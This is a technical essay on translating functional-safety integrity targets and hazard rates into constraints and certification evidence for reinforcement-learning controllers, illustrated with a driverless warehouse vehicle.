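# Safety integrity targets as specifications for learning AI agents

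## Hazard rates, safety integrity levels and learning controllers

Safety integrity targets are numerical limits on how often a safety function, such as the automatic brake on a train or the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, may fail dangerously. They come from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control equipment whose malfunction can hurt people. In the younger field of safe reinforcement learning, researchers train controllers by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and set mathematical limits on the harm a controller may cause while it maximizes its reward. Since both fields express acceptable harm as a number, a designer might copy the number from the safety specification straight into the training problem.

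For example, a learned controller, whose rule for choosing actions comes from training rather than from a programmer, might steer a vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. The specification allows the vehicle to enter an occupied area less than once in $10^7$ hours. That is about 1,140 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, but a fleet of a thousand running round the clock would accumulate that many hours in a little over a year. The engineers must decide what instructions to give the training algorithm and what evidence would convince a certifier that the resulting controller keeps to the limit. Solving the first problem does not solve the second, because a controller could meet the limit without anyone being able to show it.

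### From hazard to tolerable rate

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007), a report from the European committee for electrotechnical standards, adds that the state leads to an accident only under certain external conditions. The vehicle in an occupied aisle is therefore a hazard even when everyone steps aside. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the railway standards, the tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest rate allowed for a hazard, per hour and per function.

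The choice of that rate usually starts from a target for the whole system, well above the level of the function in question. *Regulatory Article 1230*, from British military regulators, traces the aviation figures to old accident records, which showed roughly $10^{-7}$ crashes per flying hour from technical causes. A large airliner is assumed, in round numbers, to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal crash. The International Federation of Airworthiness divides the $10^{-7}$ among them, which leaves $10^{-9}$ per hour for each.

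Railway engineers take more steps. *Functional apportioning of safety requirements on railway signalling systems*, a method paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, starts with the number of deaths a year that society will accept from railways, allots a share of them to signalling, divides that share among safety functions, and then divides each function's share among pieces of equipment. The early steps are political. CENELEC assigns them to the railway authority, which lists the hazards and their tolerable rates. It assigns the supplier the task of working out what can cause each hazard and how much of the tolerable rate to allot to each cause.

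If faulty steering alone or faulty braking alone could put the vehicle among people, their rates add, and the sum has to stay under the vehicle's total. If two things must go wrong together, engineers can multiply their probabilities and give each part an easier target, but only if the two are independent. CENELEC considers items functionally independent only if they share no common cause of failure, whether wear or a design mistake. Suppose this division leaves the warehouse vehicle's steering function a share of $10^{-7}$ per hour.

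European railway law offers a shortcut, which is to base the target on the severity of the accident. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets a design target of at most $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour for a function whose failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths. The target is $10^{-7}$ if the likely result is an accident that affects very few people and kills at least one. This second figure is also reasonable for a pallet truck. "Directly" means without any further failure, and designers may use a weaker target if they can demonstrate that barriers outside the system keep the overall safety the same.

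Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, followed this procedure for driverless main-line trains. They gave each function an initial rate according to severity, then relaxed it if they found independent barriers. A barrier can be another machine, a member of staff or the terrain (a train with its holding brake off rolls away only if the track slopes). Their hardest case was the module that regulates traction and braking. Its designers had assumed it could stay at "basic integrity", below the lowest safety integrity level, partly to keep it compatible with existing semi-automatic trains. The analysts could not confirm this. To keep the assumption, they proposed adding barriers or having another component supervise the module's hazardous outputs. The target for driving software thus depends heavily on the machines, staff and terrain around it, which will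 matter for learned controllers too.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers sort the resulting targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The scheme is central to IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The railway standards use the same hourly bands for the THR.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | At the upper edge, one failure in about | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) |
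|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 11,400 years | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 years | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 years | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 years | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |

Each band includes its lower edge and excludes its upper one. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, and it applies to functions that work continuously or that the equipment calls on more than once a year. PFD is the average probability that a function fails when something calls on it, and it applies to functions that wait, such as a shutdown valve that a plant needs once in several years. The two scales differ by a factor of $10^4$, roughly the number of hours in a year. Steering is continuous, so the vehicle's limit belongs on the hourly scale, and because the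 limit is "less than" $10^{-7}$, the matching band is SIL 3. (A THR of exactly $10^{-7}$ would fall in SIL 2. People do trip over this.)

The table stops at $10^{-9}$ per hour and $10^{-5}$ per demand because, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), those limits were the best that relatively complex systems, including programmable electronics, could achieve at the time. Simple devices may do better.

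Aviation has no SILs, but the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aeroplanes, *AC 25.1309-1B*, similarly ties severity to an average probability per flight hour: on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less for catastrophic failure conditions, $10^{-7}$ for hazardous ones and $10^{-5}$ for major ones. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. Carmakers grade hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, by severity, exposure and how easily a driver could avert the harm. These grades do not correspond directly to hourly rates.

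Driverless warehouse trucks are covered by ISO 3691-4, which uses "performance levels" from a to e. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a certification company's guide to the 2020 edition, detecting people and controlling the brakes both require level d, which corresponds to the SIL 2 band. Steering has no required level. People who step sideways into the truck's path are outside the scope. A newer edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots. The example here is somewhat artificial because it sets a SIL 3 target for a function that had no required level in the 2020 edition, which relied on detection and brakes to protect people. It is unusual for a manufacturer to want the learned controller itself to keep people safe.

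### Random and systematic failure

Bell, a former chair of an IEC working group on functional safety, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic faults. Random hardware failures occur at unpredictable times and result from physical faults such as wear in a relay. Systematic faults are errors in specification or design, such as a specification that omits the case of a person kneeling behind a pallet. The IEC defines a systematic failure as one that "occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs" or conditions of use.

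Engineers can estimate the rate of failures from wear using component data, but they have no accepted way to do this for design errors. CENELEC's members agreed that it is not feasible to quantify systematic integrity, and they use the SIL to keep measures against design errors in balance with measures against wear. IEC also accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failure, but it lets a manufacturer treat the target for a function as achieved after meeting all the standard's requirements. A claim of "less than $10^{-7}$ per hour" therefore combines a calculated hardware failure rate with a prescribed way of working, and it covers design errors only by convention.

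The standards committees declined to quantify systematic failures, which is awkward for learned controllers because almost all their mistakes are systematic. The computer running the controller can break like any other, but a trained network that steers towards a person on a given set of sensor readings will do so again on the same readings. Even if the controller picks its actions partly at random, the probabilities come from training rather than wear. The failures look random because nobody knows when the bad combination of lighting, load and pedestrian will turn up in the warehouse. They still have a frequency, which depends on the operational profile, meaning the situations the vehicle meets in use and how often each occurs. Constrained training tries to put a number on these failures.

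Some railway engineers consider the gap too wide for now. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written at the train manufacturer Alstom, says that the industry applies AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, and contrasts the THR table with the 80–99% accuracy typically targeted for AI models. Accuracy is measured per decision and a hazard rate per hour, but the paper's conclusion still holds when the units are matched. A detector that makes ten decisions a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors an hour. Most of these are probably harmless because the next reading corrects them, but to reach $10^{-7}$ incursions per hour, all but about one in 3.6 billion errors would have to be harmless.

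### The vehicle as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a control task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the controller chooses an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The controller receives a reward and, in the constrained version, a cost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

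For the vehicle, the state contains its position, speed and load, and the positions and movements of everyone nearby. The action is a steering and speed command, issued ten times a second. The transition probabilities account for tyre grip and what pedestrians do next. The vehicle receives a reward for each pallet it delivers. The cost is 1 at the step when the vehicle enters an occupied area and 0 at every other step, including later steps spent there, so the total cost equals the number of hazardous events.

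A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Here, it is a six-minute delivery from dock to rack, or 3,600 steps. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, subject to a limit on cost. That limit can apply to the average cost, the probability of any cost, or the cost of every possible run, and the choice matters a great deal.

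Most algorithms also discount. They multiply a reward or cost that arrives $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that the quantity they optimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

for rewards $r_t$, and the same sum with $c_t$ for costs. This keeps long sums finite and makes learning more stable. It also changes what the algorithm treats as harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, an incursion one minute ahead is 600 steps away and carries a weight of about 0.0024. A hazard rate contains no such factor: an incursion in the vehicle's nine-thousandth hour counts exactly as much as one in its first.

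A second mismatch is that the state in the mathematical model includes everything relevant to what happens next, while a real vehicle has only its sensor readings, which don't show a person behind a rack. A partially observable Markov decision process can represent this missing information, but it is considerably harder to solve. The transition probabilities in a simulator are also estimates of how the warehouse behaves, so a policy that stays within its cost limit in training has done so only under those estimates.

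### Frozen controllers, learning controllers and confidence

Engineers can freeze the policy after training and then install it, so that every hour of testing is evidence about the same controller that will later drive among people. They can also let the policy keep learning in use, but then its past record describes an earlier version of the policy. To improve, the controller may also have to try actions near people whose outcome it cannot yet predict. CENELEC advises engineers to review the risk analysis and the design analysis whenever they introduce safety-related changes. Under that advice, a controller that updates itself every night would need a daily review. As a compromise, engineers can collect data in use, retrain the policy elsewhere and occasionally release a new frozen version, treating each release as a design change.

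Even for a frozen controller, a test can't determine the exact failure rate. Suppose the vehicle drives for 1,000 hours without an incursion. A vehicle with a true rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, a thousand times the limit, would do the same about nine times in ten. So testers state an upper bound on the rate together with a confidence level, which is how often the statistical procedure gives a correct bound. At 95% confidence, the procedure would set the bound below the true rate for at most one in twenty controllers over many tests.

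The limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour applies to the vehicle's behaviour, while the 95% describes the reliability of the tester's method. The remaining 5% is therefore neither the vehicle's failure probability nor the probability that this particular vehicle breaks its limit. Calculating that second probability would require an assumption, made before the test, about how safe the vehicle was likely to be. If the certifier asks for 99% instead, the manufacturer needs more evidence, but the vehicle's safety does not change.

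## How certifiers show that a failure rate is met

A certifier can assess the warehouse vehicle's steering without waiting $10^7$ hours for an incursion. For the hardware, the manufacturer calculates a failure rate from the failure records of individual parts, and the certifier checks the calculation. Software has no comparable records, so the certifier checks how the engineers specified, wrote and tested it. Both procedures are hard to apply to a learned controller.

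### Adding up the hardware

The calculation starts with failure data for components. Angle sensors and motor drives go into many products, so their makers can collect operating hours much faster than the maker of one vehicle. Ten thousand sensors in use for five years accumulate about $4.4 \times 10^8$ hours. If the true failure rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour, about 44 failures are expected in that time, which is more than enough to estimate the rate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires failure data to have a confidence level of at least 70%.

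Only some failures are dangerous. A sensor that goes silent makes the vehicle stop, while one that freezes at a plausible angle lets it drive on in the wrong direction. Engineers therefore take the dangerous failure rate $\lambda_D$ of each part and subtract the failures that built-in diagnostics catch in time to stop the vehicle. If the diagnostics catch a fraction $DC$, the undetected rate is

$$\lambda_{DU} = (1 - DC)\,\lambda_D.$$

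Suppose the vehicle needs a sensor, a computer and a motor drive to steer, and the undetected failure of any one of them can send it off course. Engineers say that such parts are in series. With invented but realistic figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour | Fraction caught by diagnostics | Undetected dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle sensor | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 90% | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
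| Control computer | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99% | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Motor drive | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 90% | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Sum | | | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The summed failure rate is in the SIL 2 band, but the steering function needs a rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour. The motor drive's rate alone is at least that high, so the designers add a second drive, with either one able to hold the vehicle on course.

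To recalculate, they draw a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and its possible causes branching below. The hazard now occurs only if both drives fail, so they multiply the two failure probabilities. If mechanics test both drives fully once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the rate at which both fail independently between tests is about $(10^{-7})^2 \times 8760 \approx 9 \times 10^{-11}$ per hour.

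That figure is too optimistic, because the drives share a power supply, a hot compartment and perhaps a manufacturing defect. Engineers allow for this by assuming that some fraction of failures, called $\beta$, affects both drives at once. With $\beta = 5\%$, the shared failures contribute $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, more than fifty times the independent ones. The new total is about $6.5 \times 10^{-8}$, inside the SIL 3 band. The value of $\beta$ usually comes from a scored checklist of factors such as physical separation, so this calculation also involves some judgement. The IEC lists new requirements on diagnostics and common-cause failures among the changes in the next edition of the standard's hardware part.

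A low enough total failure rate is also not sufficient. To guard against optimistic failure data, one of the two routes in the 2010 edition limits a complex part without a backup to at most SIL 2 unless at least 99% of its failures are either safe or detected. If half of the sensor's failures are dangerous, only 95% of its failures are safe or detected, so the vehicle needs a second sensor even if the total meets the target.

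This method works because engineers can divide the equipment into parts that already have service records from other systems, so nobody has to observe the complete steering system for thousands of years. But the weights of a trained network have no separate service records, and CENELEC points out in a draft amendment to its railway software standard that machine learning does not break system requirements down into traceable components.

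Duplication also helps less. Two copies of the same network, given the same sensor readings, make the same mistakes, so $\beta$ is close to 100%. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists ways to make the copies differ, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. These should lower $\beta$, but someone would have to measure by how much.

### Rigour in place of a rate

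For conventional software, the safety integrity level (SIL) determines how carefully engineers must work. IEC 61508 grades the result as a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, which expresses confidence that an element is sufficiently free of design faults for use at the corresponding SIL. The required techniques depend on the capability the software needs. From SIL 3 upwards, for example, the 2010 edition highly recommends tests that run every branch of the code. At SIL 4, it adds tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

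People often confuse the required SIL with the achieved systematic capability (SC), and IEC lists a clearer separation between them among the changes in the third edition. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, such as steering, while a systematic capability applies to an element, such as the steering program, and is not measured in failures per hour. The rules for combining elements are also conventions. They allow two sufficiently independent SC 2 elements to count together as SC 3 without multiplying any probabilities.

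Critics object that following the prescriptions for SIL 3 does not establish a failure rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour. The inference requires that stricter methods lead to fewer faults, that fewer faults lead to fewer failures, and that the reduction in failures is large enough to reach the SIL 3 band. The first step is plausible. The second is less reliable because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. In a 1984 study of IBM software, Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running. A team could remove hundreds of such faults without noticeably changing the failure rate, and still miss one that causes a failure every week. For the third step, IEC describes its requirements against systematic faults as based on experience and judgement gained in industry, which is a reasonable basis for good practice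 but does not measure how much the failure rate falls.

Defenders of the convention can argue that a certifier can check whether a team reviewed its specification but can't directly check a failure rate of $10^{-7}$. The convention also puts the most effort where failure would be worst. Both points seem right to the extent that the software resembles what the industry has experience with, and a neural network doesn't resemble it much. One sensor reading can run nearly every line of the network's code, so a test report showing full branch coverage is almost worthless as evidence of how the vehicle will steer.

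Aviation authorities do not infer a failure rate for software from how it was developed. Their main software guidance, DO-178C, sorts software into levels A to E according to the worst consequence of a malfunction, and sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Under DO-178C, developing software to a level does not assign it a failure rate, and safety engineers cannot use the level as they would a hardware failure rate. The figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions therefore applies to functions even though the calculation includes no failure rate for their software.

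### Can a program have a failure probability?

Engineers have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to assign software a failure probability. Some say it doesn't, because a program does not wear out and always produces the same output from the same input and internal state. In their view, a program is either correct or incorrect, and anyone who knows it is incorrect should repair it rather than estimate how often it will fail.

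The reply is that the inputs arrive at random even though the program does not behave at random. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ occurs in use, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the program fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. Then the probability of failure is

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\, f(x).$$

Even though $f$ is deterministic, $p$ can be any number between 0 and 1. For example, the vehicle might steer wrongly only when someone kneels behind a half-loaded pallet in dim light. If this happens once in 100 hours in one warehouse and once in 100,000 hours in another, the same program has failure rates of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-5}$ per hour. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile, so the sceptics are right that a program has no failure rate of its own.

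I think this settles whether the probability exists, but it does not make the probability any easier to find.

Calculating the failure rate requires knowing which situations cause failure and how often they occur, but anyone who knew of the failures would repair them. Certifiers can instead test for a long time, but Butler and Finelli showed in the early 1990s that testing for the strictest targets would take impractically long.

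The reliability theorists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed another approach, judging how probable it is that a program contains no relevant fault. That probability might be high for a short shutdown program with a formal proof of correctness. Certifiers cannot use this argument for a steering network that makes occasional errors in its developers' tests.

Based on that difference, Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose giving a learned system part of the budget for random dangerous failures. Braband works at Siemens Mobility and Schäbe at the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They observe that safety engineers treat conventional software as deterministic and rely on the prescribed methods to make its faults negligible. A learned system is a statistical model fitted to a sample, so it will have some probability of error however carefully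 the team works.

In the steering example, the hardware accounts for $6.5 \times 10^{-8}$ of the $10^{-7}$ per hour, which leaves at most $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour for the network. At that limit, if the network makes ten decisions a second, about one in $10^{12}$ can lead to an incursion.

The terminology is open to question, since a frozen network's mistakes are systematic failures. But the proposed way of counting them has an advantage, because a manufacturer could normally enter them in the sum as zero if they were classed as systematic.

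Braband and Schäbe illustrate the statistics with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurement follows a normal distribution in each group, and the classifier calls everything above a threshold $z$ "right". If the left group has mean $m_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$, the probability of misclassifying a left object is

$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - m_L}{\sigma_L}\right),$$

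where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To get $\alpha$ down to $10^{-7}$, the threshold has to be 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. But the classifier has to learn the mean from a sample. With 100 examples, the estimate could plausibly be 0.2 standard deviations too low, and the true error probability would then be $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, almost three times the target. This also assumes that the distribution is still exactly normal five standard deviations out, where 100 examples provide essentially no information. A steering network has thousands or millions of learned parameters and no known distribution to start from.

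### Where the standards place learned components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence at SIL 2 to SIL 4, but this advice concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system. Braband and Schäbe argue that AI that performs a controller's normal function is a different case. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is meant to help developers with such cases. Manufacturers can use it as a source of information but cannot claim conformity to it as they could to a standard.

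TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, summarise the definitions, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, which IEC circulated in February 2025, uses the classes to set its scope:

| Technology class | Definition | Treatment in the draft of IEC 61508-1 |
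|---|---|---|
| Class I | Engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards | The standard applies |
| Class II | Engineers cannot fully develop and review it that way | The standard applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| Class III | Engineers cannot develop and review it with existing techniques | SILs can apply to the hardware that runs it |

The scope clause does not mention class III. IEC adds in a note that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that executes algorithms of any class. A manufacturer could therefore put a class III steering network on a SIL 3 computer, and the certificate would cover the computer. (The corresponding sentence in the draft software part lists classes II and III but has lost its verb, so it doesn't help.)

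It is hard to tell from the definitions which class a particular network belongs to. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, Steimers and Bömer criticised a draft of TR 5469 for this. They wrote that the classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, not on features of the technology. Yet TR 5469 was written because those standards lacked provisions for AI. Under these definitions, a better verification method might move a steering network from class III to class II without any change to the network.

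TR 5469 also grades how a system uses AI. At usage level A1, the AI makes automatic decisions inside the safety function, as the learned steering controller does if people's safety depends on it. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it. Flehmig and colleagues chose level D for a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators see the forecast, but a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it, so the designers don't have to show a failure rate for the AI. The warehouse vehicle's equivalent of that shutdown would be a conventional scanner and brake.

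TR 5469 describes a three-stage procedure for technology that existing standards do not fully cover. Egawa and Mariani, who presented the report while it was still a draft, name the stages as acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data, and processing inputs to generate outputs. At each stage, engineers select desirable properties such as robustness or verifiability, choose methods to achieve them, and set acceptance criteria. Example criteria include performance measures for single pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. None of these is a rate per hour, and converting one into a rate requires an operational profile and a model of which errors cause harm.

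TS 22440 is meant to turn this material into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as containing requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's entry for Part 3 lists the comment period on the committee draft as having closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

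According to IEC, voting on the third edition of IEC 61508-1 closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition is still the published one in December 2026. If the new edition keeps the draft's wording and appears before TS 22440, manufacturers of class II systems will have to meet requirements that are not yet available in final form.

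Railway standardisers are more cautious. In April 2026, CENELEC opened for comment a draft amendment to EN 50716, the railway software standard. The draft clarifies how developers may use AI, especially in tools for writing and testing software, but adds no technical requirements and keeps the existing restrictions. Under CENELEC's approach to learned functions that need a SIL, engineers would develop the model's software, the training algorithm and probably the underlying platform by the ordinary rules, but the trained software would need something beyond those rules.

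CENELEC is not confident that existing or emerging techniques can solve four difficulties. First, training data must be complete enough that an unrepresented situation is sufficiently unlikely to occur. This is a question about probability, but the draft sets no threshold for "sufficiently unlikely". Second, testers can't tell how much of the trained software's behaviour they have covered. Third, validators must establish that the software learned the correct function, but people use machine learning precisely where they can't fully specify that function. The fourth difficulty is adversarial attacks and missing causality.

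The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers applications that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It includes supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning, so an aircraft counterpart of the warehouse vehicle would be outside its scope for both reasons. In November 2025, EASA issued a formal proposal for AI trustworthiness guidance.

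The concept paper asks for one kind of number, a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. The bound covers average error and normally assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. For large networks, it is often too loose to be useful even at error rates of a few per cent, let alone $10^{-7}$.

### Process evidence for reinforcement learning

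Until the standards cover AI, manufacturers have to make their own safety case. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), by a working group of British engineers, describes a gap in showing that AI complies with conventional good practice and calls for alternative safety arguments to fill it. Two methods adapt such arguments to reinforcement learning.

AMLAS-RL, published in 2025 by researchers led from the University of York, extends AMLAS, an earlier York method for supervised learning. AMLAS has six stages, which would go roughly as follows for the warehouse vehicle. Engineers first define the vehicle, its surroundings and the controller's part in preventing incursions. They then translate the vehicle's safety requirement into requirements for the controller, such as keeping a metre away from any person the sensors can detect, in all the warehouse's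 lighting conditions. Next they justify the training data, then the choice of model and training method. A verification team tests the trained model on cases the developers did not use. Finally, the engineers install the model in the real vehicle, check that the assumptions still hold there and plan how to monitor it. Each stage produces evidence for a structured argument that the controller is safe enough.

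Reinforcement learning especially disrupts the data stage, because the controller generates its own data by acting. Engineers have to justify the simulator, the reward and the range of situations the controller encounters in training. A problem found in verification may require them to revise any of these, so AMLAS-RL makes the process iterative. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding, which is similar to the warehouse case.

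The limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour would enter this process at the first stage, as a requirement on the vehicle. The stages help a certifier see whether the team has overlooked something, such as the lack of kneeling people in a simulator. Engineers have to find methods elsewhere for deriving a per-decision requirement from the hourly limit and deciding how many successful tests would support that requirement.

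RL-STPA starts from hazards instead of the development process. It builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. In ordinary STPA, analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. They examine how each command could be unsafe: the controller might fail to give it, give it when it causes harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. For the vehicle, the command to steer away might come too late because a rack hides a pedestrian until the last second.

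A neural network offers little internal structure for this kind of analysis, so RL-STPA divides the task into phases and subtasks. For a delivery, these might be leaving the dock, driving along an aisle and approaching the rack. Analysts then perturb the situations that the controller faces in each subtask and look for changes that make it act unsafely. They use the hazards they find to change the reward or the sequence of training situations, and repeat the analysis at later checkpoints. The demonstration uses a drone that navigates and lands.

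Perturbation tests can expose failures that an average score hides, but they concentrate on difficult situations. If 3% of perturbed runs end in an incursion, the hourly rate in the warehouse could be far lower, depending on how often such situations arise there. Retraining also makes earlier test results out of date. STPA assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. An analyst may identify the hidden pedestrian scenario, and the team may train the controller to slow down near racks, without learning whether the remaining incursions will occur once in a thousand hours or once in ten million.

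## Expected, chance and almost-sure constraints

In constrained training, the designer writes a limit on harm into the problem that the algorithm solves. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing this limit. In all seven, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a safety condition, and only the condition differs. It can limit the average harm over many runs, the probability that a run contains any harm, or the harm in every run. A limit of 0.001 permits quite different driving in the warehouse depending on which condition the designer chooses.

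### A limit on the average

The most popular form limits the expected total cost of an episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_r^{h}\, r(s_h,a_h)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{h}\, c(s_h,a_h)\right]\le \xi.$$

Here $h$ is the time step, $H$ is the last step, and $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$. The reward $r$ and the cost $c$ have discount factors $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$, and $\xi$ is the limit. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs under the policy $\pi$, including their random starting states. Each incursion has a cost of 1, so without discounting ($\gamma_c = 1$) the constrained quantity is the average number of incursions per delivery.

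This form is popular because costs add up over time just as rewards do, so an algorithm that estimates future reward can estimate future cost in the same way. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the problem is a linear program if the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known.

For neural networks, the usual approach is a Lagrangian penalty. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. It trains the policy on $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty for an incursion in units of reward. After each batch of runs, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the average cost was above $\xi$ and lowers it if the cost was below. If a delivered pallet earns 1 and $\lambda$ is 500, a manoeuvre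 that delivers one more pallet increases the penalised reward on average if its incursion risk is below 1 in 500. If that leads to too many incursions, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, which lowers this risk threshold.

A designer could also fix the penalty for failure in advance, but the people responsible for a system usually want an explicit limit on failure, and it is hard to guess which penalty will keep failures within it.

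*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a variant that divides the total cost by the number of steps. This average cost per step looks most like an hourly hazard rate, but the conversion needs some care and is covered in the next section.

### A limit on the probability of any incursion

A joint chance constraint limits how probable it is that anything goes wrong during the episode:

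$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(\text{at least one of } s_0,\dots,s_H \text{ lies in } S_{\text{unsafe}}\big)\le\xi.$$

$\mathbb{P}_\pi$ is the probability over runs under the policy, and $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of unsafe states. The constraint is "joint" because it covers all the steps together. The limit $\xi$ is now a probability, and a delivery with one incursion counts the same as a delivery with a hundred.

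Joint chance constraints are harder to train for. Whether a run has already failed depends on its history, so the constraint is no longer a sum of separate costs. The set of policies that satisfy it is also generally nonconvex, so a search in small steps can get stuck far from the best policy. None of the algorithms the survey lists for joint chance constraints appears in the common software packages, which mostly implement expected and almost-sure limits on total cost. A designer who uses a standard package will therefore probably train for a different condition.

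Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, developed a method for choosing landing sites on Mars. They replace the probability of failure with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller, and add a penalty $\lambda$ for each unsafe step. For a given $\lambda$, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing, in every state, the action that minimizes the expected sum of the ordinary objective and the penalties. The algorithm then calculates the policy's risk and adjusts $\lambda$, typically settling within 10 to 30 rounds. The method requires a known model of the disturbances and a fully observable state, neither of which is available in the warehouse.

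### The union bound and its converse

The replacement is safe because of a short argument that both Ono and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues use. Let $U_h$ be 1 if the vehicle is in an unsafe state at step $h$ and 0 if it isn't, and let $N=\sum_h U_h$ be the number of unsafe steps in the run. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(N\ge 1)\;\le\;\sum_{h}\mathbb{P}(U_h=1)\;=\;\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}[U_h]\;=\;\mathbb{E}[N].$$

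The inequality follows from the union bound (Boole's inequality), by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum counts a run with several unsafe steps more than once, so it can overestimate the probability but not underestimate it. The next step of the derivation holds because the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. A policy that averages at most 0.001 unsafe steps per delivery therefore has at most a 0.001 probability of any unsafe step during a delivery.

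The converse fails. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 contains 100 unsafe steps and the others contain none. The probability of any unsafe step is 0.001, but the expected number is 0.1. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\mathbb{P}(N\ge1)\times\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge1],$$

so the two quantities differ by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a bad run. For a delivery of 3,600 steps, that factor could be anything up to 3,600.

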